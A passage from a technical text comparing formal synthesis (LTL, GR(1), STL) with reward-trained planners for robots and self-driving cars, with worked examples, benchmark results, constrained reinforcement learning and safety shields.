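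A path meets the mission if the automaton returns to "round complete" forever. Since the product has finitely many states, any such path must come back to the same "round complete" pair again and again, so it contains a cycle. The algorithm therefore looks for a product state that contains "round complete", that the robot can reach, and that lies on a cycle. In this building there is only one, and its shortest cycle is

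(room B, round complete) → (hall, waiting for A) → (room A, waiting for B) → (hall, waiting for B) → (room B, round complete)

The engineer can read the plan directly off the cycle.

| Robot is in | Automaton state | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Waiting for A | Room A |
| Room A | Waiting for B | Hall |
| Hall | Waiting for B | Room B |
| Room B | Round complete | Hall |

The hall appears twice, with a different move each time, so this planner needs the automaton's memory. Some tasks need no memory. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a car at a traffic light only has to detect the colour, while a car at a junction with stop signs must keep track of how many cars arrived before it.

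An ordinary model checker can do the search. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use it to check the claim that no path meets the specification. If a path does meet it, the model checker returns one as a counterexample, and the machine can follow that path. They demonstrate this on two traffic lights that must never be green together and must each turn green again and again. The formula for these requirements has nearly the same form as the one for the patrol mission.

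Suppose builders block the door between the hall and room B, so that the only way in is through room C. Every path to room B then passes through "failed", and the search finds no suitable cycle. Because the search covers the whole product, this proves that no planner can carry out the mission on this floor. The engineers have to unblock the door or change the mission. If they had instead trained a planner by trial and error and it had done badly, they would not know whether the task was impossible or the training was poor.

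The search time is proportional to the size of the product, so ten times as many regions take about ten times as long. Long formulas are a bigger problem, because the automaton can grow exponentially with the number of operators. An endless patrol of k rooms needs only k + 2 automaton states, since the robot can visit them in a fixed order. A mission to visit k rooms once each, in any order, needs an automaton that records which rooms the robot has already visited, and 20 rooms have about a million possible combinations.

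### When moves can fail

Real robots slip and doors stick, so the engineer replaces the floor model with an MDP, which makes the product an MDP as well. A fixed sequence of moves is no longer enough, because one slip would take the robot off it. The planner needs an action for every product state the robot might reach.

The algorithm starts by finding accepting end components, which are sets of product states in which the robot can satisfy the mission forever. In every state of such a set, the robot has at least one action that cannot take it outside the set. These actions can take it from any state in the set to any other, and at least one state contains "round complete". If the robot keeps trying all of these actions, it will complete rounds forever with probability one.

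The greatest satisfaction probability then equals the greatest probability of reaching one of these sets. This turns a question about endless behaviour into one about getting somewhere. Value iteration answers it. Each state s gets a value V(s), which is 1 inside an accepting end component and 0 in any state from which the robot can no longer reach one. All other values start at 0, and the algorithm repeatedly applies

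V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. After k rounds, V(s) is the best possible chance of reaching a good set within k steps.

Suppose that a safe passage now joins rooms A and B, so the robot can patrol forever without risk once it reaches it. The robot starts at a charging dock and has two ways to reach the passage. If it takes a wet corridor, it arrives with probability 0.9, ends up back at the dock with probability 0.08 and slides into room C with probability 0.02. If it tries an automatic door, it gets through with probability 0.5, remains at the dock with probability 0.499 and rolls into room C with probability 0.001.

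| Steps allowed | Best chance, corridor first | Best chance, door first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.972 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| No limit | 0.980 | 0.998 |

With only one or two steps available, the robot should take the corridor. With more time, it should try the door, because a door that stays shut uses up only one step, while sliding into room C makes the mission fail permanently. If the robot always picks the door, its chance p of completing the mission satisfies p = 0.5 + 0.499p, which gives p ≈ 0.998.

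Wongpiromsarn and colleagues compute such probabilities by linear programming instead. In this example, the linear program finds the smallest p for which p ≥ 0.9 + 0.08p and p ≥ 0.5 + 0.499p. The corridor's inequality requires p to be at least 0.978 and the door's requires at least 0.998, so the answer is again 0.998. A related linear program uses the expected number of times the robot takes each action as its variables. It can handle several requirements together, such as limits on the probability of danger and on expected fuel use.

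### Why an endless patrol can have no chance of success

Without the safe passage, the robot has to cross the hall every time it goes from one room to the other. If each crossing carries an independent 1 per cent risk of ending up in room C, the probability of n crossings without a failure is 0.99ⁿ.

| Crossings | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| Endless | 0 |

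No planner can give the endless patrol a success probability above zero. Every cycle that includes both rooms also includes a crossing that might end in room C, so the product has no accepting end component. Value iteration therefore gives zero for every state, and the most careful planner scores the same as the most reckless one. The probability would still be zero if the risk were only 0.01 per cent per crossing, although the robot would then make 10,000 crossings on average before it failed.

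An engineer with this problem should change the planner's objective. One option is to set a length for the patrol, such as a shift of 100 crossings. For a 95 per cent chance of completing the shift, the risk of failure must be no more than about one in 1,950 per crossing. The automaton must then count crossings, which makes the product up to about 100 times larger. Another option is to maximise the expected number of rounds before the first failure. Safer planners then score higher than riskier ones, but the score does not measure how likely the robot is to finish a given shift.

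### Planning against an opponent

An engineer can describe a wet floor reasonably well with probabilities, but may have no reliable probabilities for what another driver will do. Reactive synthesis doesn't need them. It treats planning as a game against an opponent that controls everything in the environment and tries to make the planner break its specification. A planner that wins against every possible opponent will also meet the specification when the other driver is just careless.

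Wongpiromsarn and colleagues apply this to a left turn across oncoming traffic. They divide the junction into ten cells. The autonomous car goes from cell 7 to cell 8, crosses the oncoming lane in cell 4 and leaves by cell 9. The oncoming vehicle goes through cells 0 to 6 in order, including cell 4. In each step, the oncoming vehicle either stays put or moves forward one cell. The autonomous car sees this, then either stays put or moves forward one cell itself. It must reach cell 9 without ever being in cell 4 at the same time as the oncoming vehicle.

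For simple goals of this kind, an algorithm can work backwards. It starts with the set of positions in which the car has already reached its goal. It then adds every position from which the car can answer any move by the other driver with a move that leads into the set, and repeats this step until there are no more positions to add.

| Round | Car in cell | Other vehicle in cell |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | Any |
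| 1 | 4 | Any except 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0, 1, 2, 5 or 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0, 1, 5 or 6 |
| 4 | Nothing to add | |

The car can guarantee that it reaches cell 9 from every position in the table. For example, if it is in cell 7 while the other vehicle is in cell 1, it can drive through cell 4 one step ahead of the other vehicle. Most passengers would dislike passing this close, but the specification only forbids the two vehicles from sharing a cell. An engineer who wants a larger gap has to add that requirement to the specification.

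Five collision-free positions are missing from the table. In one of them, the car is in cell 7 and the other vehicle is in cell 2. The other driver can reach cell 4 in two steps and park there forever. The car can avoid a collision by waiting, but it cannot guarantee that it will ever complete the turn.

Real drivers rarely park in the middle of a junction for good, so Wongpiromsarn and colleagues add an assumption that the other vehicle is in cell 6, beyond the crossing point, infinitely often. The requirement becomes

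GF(other in 6) → GF(car in 9)

The car can now win by waiting until the other vehicle reaches cell 5 or 6 and then crossing. If the other driver parks in cell 4, the assumption is false and the formula holds even though the car never arrives. The ban on sharing cell 4 still applies, because it is part of the rules for the car's moves.

### The GR(1) fragment and its cost

This formula belongs to a fragment of LTL known as GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Its formulas have the form

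(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

The conditions on the left are assumptions about the environment, and those on the right are guarantees the planner must provide. The rules of the game also specify the permitted starting positions and moves. A patrol robot that depends on people to open a door could have the specification GF(door_open) → (GF(roomA) ∧ GF(roomB)), with entry to room C ruled out as a move. Requirements such as "after every alarm, go to the exit" can also be written in this form by adding a small automaton.

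Researchers use GR(1) because planning from full LTL can require an enormous amount of computation. The automaton for an LTL formula may be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may be nondeterministic, meaning it can have several possible next states for the same labels. A planner in a game has to choose its move without knowing what the opponent will do later, so it cannot use an automaton whose correct next state depends on the future. The algorithm must first make the automaton deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially again. If planning took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a formula with n operators, it would take 256 steps for three operators, about four billion for five and more than 10³⁰⁸ for ten. These numbers only illustrate the worst case, and many formulas require much less computation.

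For GR(1), the time is proportional to m × n × N³, where N is the number of states in the game. Doubling the number of rooms to patrol roughly doubles the time if the map stays the same, while doubling the number of states multiplies it by about eight. N can still be very large. If a building has 20 doors that can each be open or closed, the model needs about a million times as many states as it would with every door fixed.

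### Planning with distances and deadlines

Specifications with deadlines and distances need STL, which Mehdipour and colleagues found to be the preferred logic for traffic rules in the work they reviewed. One reason is that engineers can turn an STL formula into an optimisation problem, usually a mixed-integer program. Some variables in the program, such as positions and speeds, can take any value in a range, while others can only be 0 or 1. The solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints and minimise the objective function.

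Take a robot at the start of a corridor that can drive up to 2 metres per step and must get at least 5 metres along within three steps. In STL this is F[0,3](x ≥ 5). The engineer adds a variable zₜ for each step t, which can be 0 or 1, and writes

xₜ ≥ 5 − 10(1 − zₜ) for each t, and z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1

If zₜ is 1, the constraint becomes xₜ ≥ 5. If zₜ is 0, it becomes xₜ ≥ −5, which is true everywhere in the corridor. The sum forces at least one zₜ to be 1, so the robot has to be at or past the 5-metre mark at some step. It can be at most 2, 4 and 6 metres along after one, two and three steps, so the solver must set z₃ to 1. If the cost is the distance driven, the robot stops at exactly 5 metres, with a robustness of 0. If the solver maximises robustness instead, the robot drives to 6 metres, with a robustness of 1. With a deadline of two steps, the solver reports that there is no solution.

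The other operators work in a similar way. To keep out of a rectangular room, the robot must be to the left of it, to the right of it, in front of it or behind it, which takes four of these variables per step. A 50-step plan therefore has 200 variables and about 10⁶⁰ combinations. A good solver can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in time for a moving vehicle.

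Engineers can limit the work by planning only a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first part of the plan and planning again, which is called model predictive control. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a two-level planner for a self-driving car that uses this method. The upper level turns traffic rules into mixed-integer constraints and uses a simple model of the car. The lower level monitors the STL rules with more detailed models and corrects the differences. The planner runs in real time, but it assumes a deterministic environment, in which nothing happens by chance.

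Some designers add the weighted robustness of each rule to the objective instead of making the rule a constraint. The solver can then always return a plan, but the plan may break a rule slightly if doing so improves the rest of the objective enough. The method then has much in common with reward maximisation.

### What researchers have built

Reactive synthesis began as a method for concurrent programs, which run at the same time and respond to each other. Researchers later adapted it to robot controllers, and Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas as an example. Like a concurrent program, the controller has to respond suitably to each input it receives from its surroundings throughout the mission.

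The size of the state space soon became the main problem. On a three-lane road that is L cells long, where each cell may contain an obstacle, there are 3L places for the car and 2³ᴸ arrangements of obstacles, which gives 3L × 2³ᴸ states. For a road of ten cells per lane, that is about 32 billion. To avoid this, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray (2012) planned a short stretch at a time. A horizon of two cells per lane has only 384 states.

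Short plans can lead into a dead end, so the method includes two safeguards. It divides the states into groups ordered by distance from the goal, and each short plan must end in a group closer to the goal than the one it started in. The engineer also finds a condition that must hold throughout and that ensures the next short problem always has a solution. If every short problem is solvable, the plans together meet the full specification.

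Wongpiromsarn and colleagues tested this in simulation on a road network of 282 cells. The car had to visit two marked cells infinitely often, avoid obstacles, stay in the right lane unless something blocked it, and enter an intersection only when it was clear. The condition that had to hold throughout was roughly that obstacles never surrounded the car and that it left its lane only when an obstacle was in the way. The full problem had around 10⁸⁷ states, but each short problem had at most 4,608, and they report that an ordinary laptop of the time solved one in about 1.5 seconds.

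This is an impressive reduction, but it relies on an engineer's insight to find a suitable condition for each kind of problem, and the method may fail to find a plan even when one exists. The result also depends on mild assumptions about how the environment behaves. It comes from a simulation, so it is evidence about how much computation the method needs, not about how well it would drive on a street.

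Without such a shortcut, the computation needed can grow quickly, as it does for a museum guide robot. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018) gave the robot a map of eight places and required it to take groups through two exhibitions in order, forever. They also gave it preferences, such as keeping out of the library, that it could not satisfy all at once. Their algorithm searches for a planner with a limited number of internal states and raises the limit if it finds none.

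| Limit on internal states | Clauses in the logical problem | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,366 | 0.12 s | No planner |
| 4 | 125,224 | 0.57 s | No planner |
| 6 | 289,798 | 2.9 s | No planner |
| 8 | 596,430 | 959 s | Planner found |
| 10 | 954,532 | Timed out | None |

The planner with eight states met all the firm requirements but only some of the preferences. A larger planner could have met more of them, but the solver timed out. Building a planner took 16 minutes for a map of eight places, but only 1.5 seconds for each stretch of the 282-cell road, so the number of places on a map doesn't reliably predict the difficulty. The difficulty depends heavily on the form of the specification and on whether the algorithm must find the best planner or just one that works.

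Probabilistic synthesis can also model the people who work with a machine. Feng and colleagues (2015) modelled a surveillance drone that flies between six waypoints while a human operator takes pictures. In the model, the operator is more likely to take a bad picture as workload and fatigue increase, and after a bad picture the drone circles again. The algorithm can then compute a route for a particular operator, such as one who tires quickly. How well the route works depends on how accurately the engineer has estimated how fast people tire.

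There is less evidence for cars in traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues describe planners built from automata and traffic rules, but these were designed for static environments with no other road users. The most popular formal technique for controlling cars is reachability analysis, which computes every position other road users could reach within the next few seconds and keeps the car out of those areas. Researchers have run it on real vehicles, but it usually covers only avoidance, such as not hitting anyone, rather than a whole mission with several goals in a particular order.

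Researchers are still looking for models simple enough to search. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) represents a highway as a grid and extends temporal logic with operators for "in front", "behind", "left" and "right". Formulas can also name the cell a vehicle is in and refer back to it later. The model checker searches for a sequence of positions that satisfies the formula. That sequence serves as a high-level plan, which a separate controller would turn into steering and braking.

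Tulcan and colleagues' worked examples use a grid of only 5 × 3 cells. Three vehicles that never share a cell can still occupy it in 2,730 ways, and over ten time steps there are more than 10³⁴ sequences if nothing restricts how they move. Two improved algorithms skip positions the vehicles cannot reach and moves they cannot make. The researchers found that these were exponentially faster than their basic version on problems such as safe following, overtaking and crossing an intersection. They recommend the algorithms for offline uses, such as generating test cases.

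## Maximising a reward and testing the result

Synthesis needs a model that an algorithm can search, and a busy street has too many possible situations for a complete search. Reward maximisation instead trains a policy by having it drive in a simulator and making the actions that lead to a higher return more likely. Engineers then test the finished policy to find out how well it drives and how often it fails.

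### The case for a reward

Driving involves many trade-offs. To give a cyclist more room, a car may have to cross a lane line. If it waits at a junction until the gap is perfectly safe, it may never leave. A reward puts progress, comfort, traffic rules and collisions on one scale. The planner maximises the average return, so a possible crash counts in proportion to its probability. An LTL formula is either satisfied or violated, so a car that touches a lane line for a moment breaks "always stay in lane" as completely as one that drives into oncoming traffic.

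Supporters of reward maximisation also doubt that anyone can write enough rules. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue that rule-based planners handle ordinary driving well but need special rules for each complex situation. One such planner, PDM-Lite, does well in the CARLA driving simulator partly because it has rules for some of the staged hazards and receives the type and details of each one, information that a car on a real street doesn't get.

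Engineers could instead train a planner to copy recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning. But most recordings show routine driving (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026, *TerraZero*), so the planner gets little practice with near misses or jaywalkers. It may also drift slightly off the recorded path into a situation that no recording covers, where its next error is likely to be larger. In a simulator, a planner can learn from the results of its own mistakes, and engineers can make rare hazards as common as they like.

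With enough training, policies develop skills that nobody programmed. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that takes turns with other cars where lanes merge, makes a multi-point turn to leave a blocked road, and changes its route when an obstruction appears 156 metres ahead. The reward has no term for any of these manoeuvres.

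Training and testing in simulation are also cheap. The Gigaflow simulator covers a million kilometres for less than $5, so the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation would cost at most about $2,200. But simulated tests can reveal only the failures that the simulator can reproduce.

### How a driving policy learns

Gigaflow, a simulator built by researchers at Apple, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a variant of one of eight maps. Every road user has to reach a destination. The policy receives the vehicle's motion, the shape of the road, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 other road users, but not their destinations. The simulator produces no camera images. Every 0.3 seconds the policy picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

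The reward adds up several terms. These are the main ones, where α is a weight that differs from one road user to another.

| Event | Reward | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 | None |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh braking, acceleration or steering | −α for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |

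A collision at 10 metres per second therefore reduces the reward by between 1 and 4 points. Smaller terms encourage the vehicle to keep moving, stay in the middle of its lane and face the right way.

Gigaflow, CaRL and TerraZero all train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's parameters step by step in whichever direction raises the expected return. The policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from each situation. After a batch of driving, PPO compares the return that followed each action with the critic's estimate. The difference is the advantage, A. Training then changes the policy to increase the average of

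min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where q is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps q between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry and the policy brakes gently with probability 0.10. The critic predicted a return of 2.0, but braking led to 2.6, so the advantage is 0.6 and the update makes gentle braking more likely in similar situations. Once its probability reaches 0.12, q is 1.2, and raising it further adds nothing to the objective. If braking had led to a return of 1.4, the update would have made it less likely, and lowering its probability below 0.08 would have added nothing to the objective. PPO limits each change because the advantages are estimated from drives with the old policy and are unreliable for a very different one. The new policy then drives another batch, and the process repeats.

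Most driving is routine, so most advantages are close to zero. Gigaflow therefore discards about 80 per cent of its samples, which more than doubles the speed of training.

All road users in a Gigaflow world share the same policy network, which is a method called self-play. The traffic around each road user therefore improves as the policy improves. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion they all got through reliably.

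A policy that trains only against exact copies of itself might come to rely on other drivers behaving as it does. To prevent this, Gigaflow draws new reward weights for each road user at the start of each run. The policy receives its own weights as an input but cannot observe anyone else's. Some road users drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. In the simulator, up to 5 per cent of them are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. After training, an engineer can change how the car drives by setting the reward weights, as with the planner that Distelzweig and colleagues trained.

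The discount factor also affects whether a car stops. In Gigaflow it is 0.999 per step, so a ten-second wait at a red light lowers the value of reaching a goal by about 3 per cent, and a one-minute wait by about 18 per cent. If a light stayed red long enough, a car could gain more reward by driving through it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training, and report that the policy also waits at the much longer red lights it sometimes encounters in benchmarks.

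### Three million kilometres between incidents

A full Gigaflow training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. In a long test afterwards, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made this test easier than training. They put 50 vehicles in each world, all driven by the same policy with its weights set for caution. They removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, used regular traffic lights, and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side. All the vehicles were at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so the test included no pedestrians or cyclists. Running a red light without a crash did not count as an incident.

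For comparison, the paper cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. Those drivers had to deal with ice, drunk drivers and children running into the road. The simulated result is good evidence that cautious copies of one policy can share a road network almost without crashing, but much weaker evidence of how the policy would perform among people.

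The researchers also tested the policy on three benchmarks with other kinds of simulated traffic, without training it on any of the benchmarks. On Waymax, which uses scenes that Waymo's cars recorded, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 runs. The researchers watched all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because the simulated traffic swerved into the car or the run began with two road users already overlapping. The researchers have published the videos, so others can check these judgements.

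### A simpler reward

Rewards with many terms can be hard to optimise. CaRL, from the University of Tübingen, builds its reward mainly on one quantity, how much of the route the car has completed:

r = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole trip is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while it does not. For example, if the factor for speeding is 0.5, a car that covers 0.2 per cent of the route while speeding earns 0.1 points instead of 0.2. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and subtracts 1 point (T).

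Without discounting, a car that crashes 30 per cent of the way along its route loses 71 points, while one that crashes at 95 per cent loses only 6. The penalty for a crash therefore depends on how much of the route is left, although the harm to people does not depend on this.

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, an older planner whose reward has separate terms for speed, position and direction. They trained PPO with each reward in CARLA and varied the number of samples per update. The scores, which run from 0 to 100, combine route completion with infraction penalties and are averaged over five training runs.

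| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly progress | 21 | 38 |

With the larger updates, the Roach policy often failed to drive at all, because a stationary car still earned points for its position and direction. CaRL's reward gives the policy fewer hints, and training with it went worse at first. But results improved with larger updates, which engineers need to run many simulators in parallel. The score rose from 31 to 64 when training used 300 million samples instead of 10 million and even larger updates.

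PDM-Lite scored 73 on the same test, helped by advance information about hazards. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster on average but completed less of its routes. More training helped CaRL a great deal, but it still scored lower than PDM-Lite, whose rules fitted the test.

### Scores on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark recreates street scenes recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its val14 test has 1,118 runs of 15 seconds each, covering 14 types of situation. In the "reactive" version, the other cars follow their lanes and adjust their speed to the vehicle in front, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. Scores run from 0 to 100.

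| Planner | How it works | Reactive val14 score |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Reward | 94.19 |
| Gigaflow | Reward | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive with rule-based scoring | Imitation and rules | 92.96 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.13 |
| CaRL | Reward | 90.60 |
| FlowDrive alone | Imitation | 85.37 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 |
| IDM | Rules | 77.33 |

TerraZero comes from Applied Intuition, which makes simulation software for vehicle developers. TerraZero takes its maps from real cities and fills them with random traffic, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers. Wu and colleagues trained its policy without human driving data. Its lead over Gigaflow is small, and unlike Gigaflow, it was trained on nuPlan's maps.

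The best reward-trained planners now score higher on this test than the best rule-based ones, and much higher than those trained only by imitation. None of the planners in the table came from synthesis, so the scores do not show that rewards are better than formal methods. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner written by hand, generates a set of candidate paths, simulates each one and picks the path with the highest weighted score for progress, safety, comfort and lane keeping. It comes with no formal proof, and choosing the highest-scoring path resembles reward maximisation over a few seconds.

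Reward training has a clearer advantage in unusual situations. InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include accident sites, construction zones and jaywalkers. On InterPlan's 80 scenes, TerraZero scored 70.87, PDM-Closed scored 42, and the best earlier planner, the rule-based SPDM, scored 63.66. SPDM needed 60 candidate paths per step to reach that score, and with the same setting it scored 91.60 on val14. With 15 candidates, it scored 92.28 on val14 but only 42.00 on InterPlan. Wu and colleagues see this trade-off as a weakness of rule-based planners, whereas TerraZero used one trained network for both tests. But they set that network's reward-weight inputs separately for each benchmark, so TerraZero was somewhat adjusted to the test too.

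### What the score leaves out

A nuPlan run scores zero if the car breaks a hard condition, for example by causing a collision. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, time to collision, keeping to the speed limit and comfort. Red-light violations do not affect the score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light can even be an advantage, because the benchmark strongly rewards progress. A planner's val14 score also doesn't indicate whether it stops for school buses.

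The test covers about four hours and 40 minutes of driving, in pieces too short to contain a mission. TerraZero scored 99.02 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. If each such collision scored zero, it had about 11, or one every 25 minutes. The scenes contain more difficult moments than ordinary driving does, and some collisions in nuPlan come from errors in the recorded data, so this is not an estimate of its crash rate on the road. But a score in the nineties can still be far from the failure rates that a safety case requires.

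Human driving is not a clear standard on val14 either. Recorded human driving scores only about 82 when replayed in reactive traffic, because the replayed car cannot respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording.

Another benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic. The recordings score 0.72, TerraZero 0.63, Gigaflow 0.62, and a policy that keeps every vehicle stationary 0.50. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies trained purely by self-play can learn effective conventions that people do not share. For example, two copies of a policy might agree on who goes first through a narrow gap, while a human driver expects the opposite. *SPACeR* (2025) names this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real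 roads.

Cornelisse and colleagues keep the reward simple and add a training term that favours human-like driving, using just 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The resulting policies coordinate with recorded drivers they have not seen before, although those drivers cannot react to a policy's mistakes.

### Reward training outside simulation

The Gigaflow, CaRL and TerraZero papers test their policies only in simulation, and all three list the move to physical vehicles as future work. The simulator gives the policies the positions of other road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. A real car's tyres and suspension also may not respond as the simulator predicts.

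Policies trained in simulation to maximise a reward can already control real robots in difficult conditions. Jaeger and colleagues cite four-legged robots that walk over rough ground, drones that race at the level of human champions, and robots that find their way around buildings or handle objects. These successes are weaker evidence about cars, because a robot can fall over or a drone can crash many times during development without hurting anyone.

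Some early evidence also comes from a real car, which Alex Kendall and colleagues trained in 2019 to follow a lane. They rewarded it for forward speed and ended the run at each infraction, but there was no other traffic. Companies that operate driverless taxis publish much less about how they train their planners, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, how much of Waymo's safety record is due to reward training.

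### A delivery robot with two routes

A small example shows what each method does with the same facts. A delivery robot can take a short route, which lasts 20 seconds and has a 2 per cent chance of taking it into a forbidden zone, or a long route, which lasts 60 seconds and has a 0.1 per cent chance. The designer gives 100 points for a delivery and subtracts 1 point per second and C points per violation. The expected returns are

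short: 100 − 20 − 0.02C = 80 − 0.02C

long: 100 − 60 − 0.001C = 40 − 0.001C

| Penalty C | Short route | Long route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0 | 39.9 | Short |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 39.0 | Short |
| 2,105 | 37.9 | 37.9 | About equal |
| 5,000 | −20.0 | 35.0 | Long |

The long route takes 40 seconds more and avoids 0.019 violations on average, which is about 2,105 seconds of delay per violation prevented. The designer has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one violation. Over 1,000 deliveries, the long route adds about 11 hours of travel and prevents 19 violations. That delay is probably worth accepting if the forbidden zone is an operating theatre, but may not be if it is a freshly mopped floor.

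If the requirement is instead to deliver the parcel with at most a 0.5 per cent chance of entering the zone, the robot cannot always take the short route, however much time it would save. The long route meets the requirement, and the engineer does not need to choose C.

If the limit is 0.05 per cent, neither route meets it. A synthesis algorithm would report this, but the reward maximiser still returns a plan. With C at 5,000, it takes the long route, which has a violation rate twice the limit. The expected return of 35 points does not show this, so an engineer would have to calculate the violation rate separately or measure it over thousands of trips.

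Supporters of rewards can reply that a fixed limit sometimes gives absurd results. Suppose one route takes 20 seconds with a 0.51 per cent risk of a violation, and another takes ten minutes with a 0.49 per cent risk. A limit of 0.5 per cent forces the robot to take the ten-minute route, which amounts to accepting about 34 days of delay for each violation prevented. A reward maximiser would choose the shorter route unless C were enormous.

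### Putting a limit on violations during training

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the engineer set a limit without guessing a penalty. Each violation adds 1 to a separate cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is no more than a limit d:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

For the delivery robot, the return now covers only the delivery and the time, and d is 0.005. If the robot takes the short route on a share x of its trips, the limit requires

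0.02x + 0.001(1 − x) ≤ 0.005, so x ≤ 0.004/0.019 ≈ 0.21

The best policy chooses the short route at random on about 21 per cent of trips. The average trip then takes 51.6 seconds instead of 60, and the violation rate is exactly 0.5 per cent. No fixed penalty leads reliably to this mixture. The short route is always better if the penalty is below 2,105, and the long route is always better if it is above. Where the two routes are equal, every mixture has the same return, including those that break the limit.

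Many algorithms therefore adjust the penalty during training. They start with a penalty λ, often zero, and after each round change it to

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − d))

where η sets the size of the change. While λ is low, the robot takes the short route. Its violation rate is 1.5 percentage points above the limit, so λ rises until it passes 2,105 and the robot switches to the long route. The rate is then 0.4 points below the limit, and λ falls until the robot switches back. Because λ rises almost four times as fast as it falls, the robot ends up using the short route in about 21 per cent of rounds.

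The average over all rounds meets the limit, but the policy from any single round may not. If only the last policy is deployed, the robot may take the short route every time. Engineers have to average the policies or check that training has settled on a mixture.

With a limit of 0.05 per cent, λ would keep rising, because even the long route exceeds the limit. This would warn that the limit may be impossible to meet but wouldn't prove it, since λ also keeps rising when a safe route exists and training has not found it. The linear program that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use for requirements on an MDP would prove that no policy meets the limit. For 0.5 per cent, it would find the same 21 per cent mixture. But it needs the probabilities in advance, whereas constrained reinforcement learning estimates them from simulated trips.

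The mixture saves time, and it is acceptable if the company set the 0.5 per cent limit to control the number of violations in a year. But on about one trip in five, the robot takes a route with a 2 per cent risk, four times the limit. If the limit has to hold for each trip once the robot has chosen its route, the robot must always take the long one.

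## Combining a learned planner with formal checks

Researchers who combine rewards with logic build limits like the delivery robot's into the machine itself. A learned planner chooses only among actions that a formal check allows.

The reward then covers matters of degree, such as speed and comfort, and a specification rules out what must never happen, so the designer no longer has to find a penalty large enough to prevent violations. The check is usually easier to compute than a complete planner because it only needs a model of the facts relevant to the rule and doesn't have to find the best way to the goal.

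A formal check can also make training safer. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reinforcement learning explores by trying random actions, which conflicts with any safety guarantee. Developers therefore train mostly in simulators, which never fully match the real world. With a check in place, a machine could learn from real driving without trying actions the check rules out.

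### How a shield is built

The component that applies the check is called a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe how to build one. The engineer first writes a reduced MDP that keeps only the features relevant to the rule. For the school-bus rule, the six states of the earlier bus model are enough, and the engineer can leave out the route and passenger comfort.

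An algorithm such as value iteration, which was also used for the robot at the charging dock, then computes the risk of each action in each state. The risk is the probability of breaking the rule if the planner takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. In the bus model, signals that are off turn on with probability 0.02 per step. Assuming that signals already on stay on for at least one more step, the risks for a car behind the bus are as follows.

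| Signals | Action | Risk of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Wait | 0 |
| Off | Overtake | 0.02 |
| On | Wait | 0 |
| On | Overtake | 1 |

The engineer then sets a limit. With a limit of 0.05, the shield allows the car to overtake while the signals are off. With a limit of zero, it blocks all overtaking, so the car stays behind the bus until the bus drives away.

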